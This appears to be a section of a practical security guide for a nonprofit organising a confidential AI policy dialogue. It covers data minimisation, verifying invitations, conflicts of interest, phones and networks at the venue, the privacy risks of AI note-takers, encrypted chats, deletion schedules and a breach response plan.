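The coordinator should first work out what personal data the meeting needs. The hotel needs names, and a visa letter may need a passport number, but the caterer only needs to know how many people are vegetarian. *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026), from the Finnish peace mediation organisation CMI, advises mediators never to store non-essential participant data. Organisers tend to ask for more than they need because adding a question to a registration form takes little effort. An emergency contact, for example, may be a participant's mother in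 Beijing, so participants can carry that number on a card in their badge holder instead of giving it to the nonprofit to store.

The participant list and the notes should be in separate accounts, and the notes should not record who said what. Replacing names with codes such as "P14" gives much weaker protection, because if one remark reveals who P14 is, an intruder can attribute all of P14's other remarks too. Notes organised by topic let an intruder learn that someone proposed a joint hotline, but not who, although in a small meeting the content may still suggest who it was.

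CISA (2024), in a guide for civil society written with nine other agencies, recommends removing account permissions that people do not need. At the nonprofit, the staff who run the website or pay the bills do not need access to the notes.

The same applies to drafts. In the earlier illustrative calculation, cutting the number of people holding a draft from 42 to eight reduced the yearly chance of a break-in from 57% to 15%. A drafting group of eight could work on the statement while everyone else reads numbered paper copies in the room. Anyone can photograph a page, so numbering only discourages copying. Where paper is impractical, a link the coordinator closes each evening is better than an attachment, which stays in 30 mailboxes indefinitely.

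People who read English slowly will struggle with a paper copy they can keep for only an hour, and may be tempted to photograph it and upload the photo to a chatbot. The organiser should allow them more time and provide a translation.

Microsoft advises organisations to disclose as little as possible about their staff's identities, affiliations and travel when booking hotels. The coordinator can reserve the rooms in the nonprofit's name without mentioning the dialogue. Hotels in many countries must record foreign guests' passports, so the local authorities can probably still find out who stayed there.

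### Invitations and unusual requests

The director should first contact the invitee personally, by phone or face to face, and say which email address all later messages will come from. The mediators in the 2017 interviews also wanted a personal relationship before they moved to messaging apps, where they could not always tell who was writing.

A nonprofit holding a private dialogue can also warn the public about fake invitations without saying what the meeting is. Its website can list its official address and a phone number for checking invitations, and state that the nonprofit never asks anyone to enter a device code, create a password, install a program or send back a web address. People the nonprofit never invited could then check a fake invitation.

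Participants cannot rely on an official address alone, because the attackers in Belgrade wrote to conference partners from a genuine account. Participants who know what the organiser never asks for can refuse such a request even when it comes from the right address.

For other unusual requests, such as sharing a file, adding a participant, changing bank details or moving the conversation to a new app, staff and participants should contact the supposed sender using a phone number or address they had before the message arrived. Igor Bandović, the Serbian think tank director, checked only with the stranger who had written to him, whereas Alex Engler told Reuters that he had asked other people in the field.

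The rule must cover the director's own emails, and staff should not have to feel rude about checking them. Jenny and colleagues describe a mediator who used the serial number of a bank note to show that the courier delivering a mobile phone had the trust of an organisation's leaders. A nonprofit can use a simpler check, such as having two people agree in person on a question that only they could answer.

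Each check takes a few minutes, but the reply can take a day if the other person is in a distant time zone. Attackers often invent deadlines to exploit this delay, so the director should tell everyone in advance that a late answer is acceptable.

### What participants should know before they accept

Jenny and colleagues write that participants can give informed consent only if they know how the mediator will protect their communications, what will happen to their data and what risks they are taking. CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* contain a similar commitment about AI tools, including to communicate clearly how data are used.

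A conversation of about 20 minutes with each invitee should cover:

- what the nonprofit will store, who can open it and when it will delete it;
- which governments may learn that the person attended;
- the possibility that someone will steal or leak the notes despite every precaution;
- the limits of the Chatham House Rule;
- whether and how the person wants to hear from the nonprofit after a break-in.

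If a government could punish the invitee, organisers should discuss the risks in person where possible, because an email listing what Beijing might do to a participant could cause trouble if Chinese officials read it. The invitee should also have options, such as staying off the published list, giving views to the facilitator privately, attending only sessions whose content will become public, or declining without giving a reason. CMI tells mediators to put participants' safety before participation rates.

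The director wants high attendance and may unintentionally understate the risk. A deputy who did not choose the participants may describe it more honestly.

Most of the mediators in the interviews left the choice of app to the parties. One argued that people who had survived a conflict understood their own security better than any mediator could. That argument is reasonable for a rebel commander, but an AI researcher attending their first policy meeting may never have thought about surveillance. Jenny and colleagues also warn that people may take a mediator's use of an app as a sign that it is safe.

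Participants can accept a risk to their own careers, but they cannot accept one on behalf of their parents. So even if everyone has agreed to attend, the organiser still has a duty to keep as little information as possible that could hurt them or their families.

### Outside pay and conflicts of interest

The same conversation is a good time to ask about money. Dickson Yeo's recruitment began with pay for ordinary political reports, and Sue Mi Terry's think tank allegedly did not know that an intelligence agency was funding one of its programmes. A small organiser could adopt four rules:

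- Staff, board members and participants declare any payment, gift or free travel they received in the past three years for work on the dialogue's subject, if it came from a government or from a client whose real funder they do not know.
- Nobody accepts outside pay for writing about the meeting.
- Anyone who receives an offer of paid writing from an unfamiliar client tells a named board member, who treats it as a useful warning and not as an accusation.
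- The nonprofit asks its donors where their money comes from, and publishes their names.

The same rules should apply to every nationality, because a rule only for Chinese participants would have missed both Yeo and Thomas Pauken. Many participants work for state universities, so they should not have to separately declare an ordinary salary from an employer everyone knows about.

A board member who has no part in choosing participants should review the answers. Usually it will be enough to tell the other participants about an interest, or to keep the person who has it out of drafting the relevant passage. Someone who hides a payment should lose their place.

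These rules are judgements based on a few court cases. A determined spy will lie, so the rules mainly help honest people who might otherwise drift into an arrangement they would regret. They also let the organiser act on a false declaration without proving espionage. The declarations are sensitive, so the board member should delete them after the meeting and keep only a note that the review took place.

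### Networks, phones and notes at the venue

After the CaptiveCrunch attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, Microsoft recommended that travellers use mobile data whenever practical and that organisations consider whether an event needs the venue's Wi-Fi. A three-day discussion meeting probably does not need it. The coordinator can buy data plans that participants download to their phones, or bring a travel router that sends all traffic through an encrypted connection to a trusted network. Mobile data does not hide a phone's location from the network operator, or from a government that can obtain the operator's records.

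Everyone should install updates before leaving home. At the venue, they should not install anything offered by a web page or network, and should look for updates only in their device's settings. Microsoft also warns against reusing work passwords on hotel or conference registration pages.

Rules for phones are harder to enforce. Jenny and colleagues describe a formal negotiation in which both parties had agreed to keep the talks confidential but spent the session posting rival messages on social media. The mediators banned phones from the room but could not stop the parties from using social media. Both sides wanted to rally their supporters. AI researchers at a private dialogue have less reason to do that, so a ban might work better there.

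A ban on devices would also guard against malware that can turn on a microphone without the owner's knowledge. The organiser could allow phones in most sessions but keep all devices outside when participants discuss what their governments might accept. A member of staff should stay with the devices to prevent tampering, and fetch the owner if an urgent call comes. People who depend on a phone for medical reasons should keep it.

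Some people put phones in Faraday bags, which block radio signals. Jenny and colleagues point out that when several phones go into one bag, they all disappear from the network at the same place, which can reveal a secret meeting. A bag also does not stop an infected phone from recording the meeting and sending the file later.

The note-taker can use paper or an old laptop that stays offline. One mediator in the interviews used only laptops, phones and printers that had never been connected to the internet. For the most sensitive session, it may be best to take no notes. Chatham House sometimes holds events "off the record" when the Chatham House Rule is not strict enough.

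### AI note-takers and assistants

An AI note-taker records a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary. It may join a video call as an extra participant, run inside the meeting software, or be a separate device in somebody's pocket. The audio usually goes to the tool provider's servers.

Many AI notetakers create a voiceprint, a biometric profile of each speaker's voice, according to *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The tools also build searchable archives of past conversations (Thomas and Pregasen, *AI Meeting Assistants*, 2026). These records are especially risky for meetings held under the Chatham House Rule, because they can attach each person's words to their name and let an intruder search years of meetings for a single term.

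*When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), by the international law firm Clifford Chance, warns that the transcription provider and its suppliers may have access to transcripts under the terms of service. It describes a privacy case in which a US court held that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper because it collected, kept and used customers' conversations for its own commercial purposes.

Note-taking software that shares transcripts automatically can expose a conversation without any intruder. In February 2025 an American engineering company dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, during a video meeting. The note-taker Fireflies.ai kept transcribing after she left, then sent her the transcript, in which a colleague hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for discrimination. A delegation that left a dialogue's video call early could receive the other side's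 private discussion in the same way. Arielle Patrick, an adviser to companies, told Fortune (2026) that clients had lost legal privilege because note-taking software sent out notes of confidential meetings.

Courts can also demand material that someone has given to an AI company. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Anthropic's Claude.

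A flaw in a note-taking service can let strangers into meetings. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a security researcher found that any user of the note-taker tl;dv could list every meeting on it, along with the organiser's email address and the code for joining. The researcher counted 181,874 meetings, including government meetings from 23 countries. About 1,000 were in progress at any moment, and he entered two of them.

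tl;dv replied that the flaw exposed no recordings, and no transcripts except those that users had made public. It disputed reports that it had left the problem open for six months, saying that it had closed one flaw earlier in the year and the second within a day of discovering it. Even on the company's account, outsiders could see participants' email addresses, which a private dialogue may most want to hide. The company also said that the meetings' organisers had let the researcher in manually under an unfamiliar name. The host of an online session should therefore admit only people on the list, and check any name that looks unfamiliar.

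The simplest rule is to ban recording and AI note-takers from every confidential session. The director should state this in the invitation and again at the start of the session. IRI, an American trade association, forbids its members to record or transcribe meetings even for personal use, because members often share views that are not final. It lets its own staff record for the minutes, but a dialogue with participants at risk should not make that exception. If a bot appears in an online session, the host can follow the University of Waterloo's *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* and remove it at once, then ban it if it comes back.

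AI assistants built into office software are easier to overlook, because they don't add a name to the participant list. *Core Principles for AI Chatbot Use in Ombuds Work* (2026), written for people who handle complaints in confidence, tells staff not to open AI sidebars, transcription or assistants during a meeting. MWI (2026), a dispute resolution organisation, forbids its members from entering identifying or sensitive information about the people and organisations they serve into AI systems. The nonprofit should apply the same rule to its notes and drafts after the meeting, when a note-taker may want a quick AI summary.

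A complete ban can exclude people. *Forums Guidance for using Artificial intelligence (AI) for note-taking* (2025), from Contact, a British charity for families with disabled children, points out that AI recording can be a useful adjustment for disabled participants, and requires consent from everyone present. A human captioner who accepts the meeting's rules is safer, but could easily cost more than everything in the table above. A cheaper option is a transcription program that runs on an offline laptop, provided the note-taker deletes the text at the end of each day.

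A ban on recording won't stop a participant who wants to record in secret. Clifford Chance mentions recording devices disguised as tie clips and credit cards, and smart glasses can also record. A small organiser has little chance of finding such devices, so the ban mainly prevents careless recording.

### What an encrypted chat leaves exposed

Participants will want a group chat for practical questions. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipients' devices can unscramble it, so neither the app's operator nor the hotel network can read it. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), CISA's advice on mobile communications begins with "use only end-to-end encrypted communications" and gives Signal as an example.

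Encrypted conversations can still expose metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, which may be enough to show that two people are in the same private dialogue. IFRC's *Maintaining confidential digital dialogue during humanitarian emergencies*, a tip sheet by Red Cross bodies and UN agencies, lists metadata among the threats to confidentiality.

Encryption also doesn't protect messages on the device itself, so anyone using a participant's unlocked phone, or a computer linked to their account, can read the chat. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* includes a report that Germany's Customs Office has connected police computers to suspects' WhatsApp and Signal accounts and received messages without breaking the encryption.

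Deleting messages does not always remove them. TechSpot reports that the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the defendant had deleted the messages and the app, because the phone had stored their text in a separate notification database. Schneier (2026), in *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database*, adds that Apple has since fixed this. Participants can reduce similar risks by setting Signal to hide the sender's name and message text in notifications.

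Attackers can also read a chat through a participant's backups. In June 2026 the FBI and CISA published a message in which attackers posed as Signal and asked users to copy out their backup recovery key. The key unlocks the whole archive of past messages, whereas a linked device mainly shows new ones. ComplexDiscovery reports that a stolen key remains valid even after the victim creates a new account on the same number. If a participant has given their key away, the others should assume that the attackers have read the chat.

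The coordinator can set messages to disappear after a week and remove people from the group when the meeting ends. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, recommends disappearing messages in case someone loses a phone or the police seize it. It also recommends small groups, because each new member could have an infected device. A 30-person chat is fine for bus times, but the drafting group should have a separate one.

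Vague language is a poor substitute for these precautions. One mediator told Jenny and colleagues that a writer could use "friends" to mean one contact and the reader could take it to mean an armed group. Their guide also reports that several mediators left messages in the drafts folder of a shared online drive, which they thought slightly safer than email. An intruder who had stolen a login session could read those messages too.

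### Deleting and publishing after the meeting

The nonprofit should set its deletion dates before the meeting, when nobody has a reason to keep or destroy a particular file. These dates would suit the example:

| Record | When to delete it |
|---|---|
| Passport numbers | When the participant has returned home |
| Dietary and access needs | One week after the meeting |
| The note-taker's original notes | After two weeks, once there is a summary without speakers |
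| Drafts and comments | When the statement is published |
| The group chat | One week after the meeting |
| Contact details | After a year, unless the person agrees to stay on the list |
| Invoices and receipts | When tax law and the funder's rules allow |

The coordinator has to look for copies in sent mail, backups, shared drives and staff phones. The nonprofit can ask participants to delete their copies, but cannot check that they have. It must stop deleting relevant records if it receives a legal demand for them or expects a lawsuit, since destroying evidence could be an offence. A deletion schedule agreed in advance makes it easier to show that earlier deletions were routine.

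The nonprofit can make some records safer by publishing them, such as the statement, the agenda, a list of its funders, a summary of the discussion and the names of participants who agree to be named. An intruder gains nothing by stealing published records, and readers can check a later forgery against them.

Deleting documents can make it harder to expose a forgery. David Satter could show how hackers had altered his report because he still had the original. The nonprofit should keep the final version of each important document on an encrypted drive stored offline. There is less reason to keep a document that is too sensitive to publish even to disprove a forgery.

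### The first day after a break-in

The nonprofit should have a one-page plan on paper, with phone numbers, in case a participant calls two weeks after a meeting to report a strange email from the coordinator's real account.

1. **Change channels.** Staff stop discussing the problem by email and use the phone or unaffected devices. The director takes charge, or the deputy if the director's account may be affected.
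2. **Save the evidence.** Someone photographs or exports the list of devices, sessions, connected applications and mail rules, downloads the sign-in records and keeps the suspicious message. They disconnect any laptop that may have malware from the internet, but do not wipe or restart it, since a restart can erase traces. If the intruder is sending messages at that moment, the next step comes first.
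3. **End the access.** From a clean device, the administrator ends every session, removes unknown devices, sign-in methods, applications and mail rules, and then changes the password.
4. **Warn participants by another route.** The director calls those who could be in danger first, in the way each of them chose before the meeting. The message should cover what the intruder may have read and which emails to ignore.
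5. **Ask for help.** Access Now's helpline and Amnesty International's Security Lab both give hands-on support to members of civil society. American groups can also report to CISA or the FBI, and British ones to the National Cyber Security Centre.
6. **Prepare for altered leaks.** One person finds the original documents and drafts a short statement that any leak may contain changes.

CISA asks that incident reports include the date, time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected and a contact person. Organisations covered by EU or British data protection law usually have 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk.

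The nonprofit should warn participants before it knows exactly what happened, because an investigation may take weeks and participants may open another fake email within hours. But the director should say plainly what is still uncertain. A participant who hears that "everything" has leaked may confess to their own government a remark that nobody else has read.

The statement about leaks needs similar care. If the nonprofit calls every document false and journalists then confirm that most are genuine, people are unlikely to believe the nonprofit about the one that is forged.

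CISA's guide recommends practising the plan, and CISA has listed a free set of scenarios for high-risk groups. An hour of practice a year is enough to find problems such as out-of-date phone numbers or a sole administrator who can't be reached during a flight.

### What secrecy costs

Strict security rules can make a dialogue look suspicious. Jenny and colleagues found that even the choice of an app can affect whether people see a mediator as impartial. A government may distrust a mediator who uses encryption, while its opponents may distrust one who does not. One mediator regularly used unencrypted channels to show the officials listening that she was no threat.

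An AI dialogue can face this problem in both countries. Chinese officials may wonder why a foreign nonprofit takes away their scientists' phones, and members of the US Congress have already asked prosecutors to investigate AI advocacy for foreign influence. The organiser can ease some of this suspicion by being open about the dialogue's existence, purpose, funders and security rules, and keeping secret only participants' personal details, who said what and positions people have not made public.

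Other mediators assume that governments are listening and say nothing that would do harm if overheard. This precaution is free and probably wise for phone calls, but a dialogue would achieve little if everyone spoke that way. Meeting online would avoid the risks of a hotel, but Jenny and colleagues cite research that found less trust in conversations by phone or text than in person.

Security rules also favour participants from rich institutions, who have new phones, generous data plans and IT support. CMI recommends data stipends for women and girls who might otherwise be left out of online consultations, and the $750 for mobile data serves a similar purpose here. The organiser should also lend equipment and let people take part on paper, so that nobody is excluded for having an old laptop.

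Security rules that take too long to follow may make a meeting less safe. If eight people have one evening to finish a statement and the approved way of sharing it is too slow, someone will photograph the draft and post it to the group chat.
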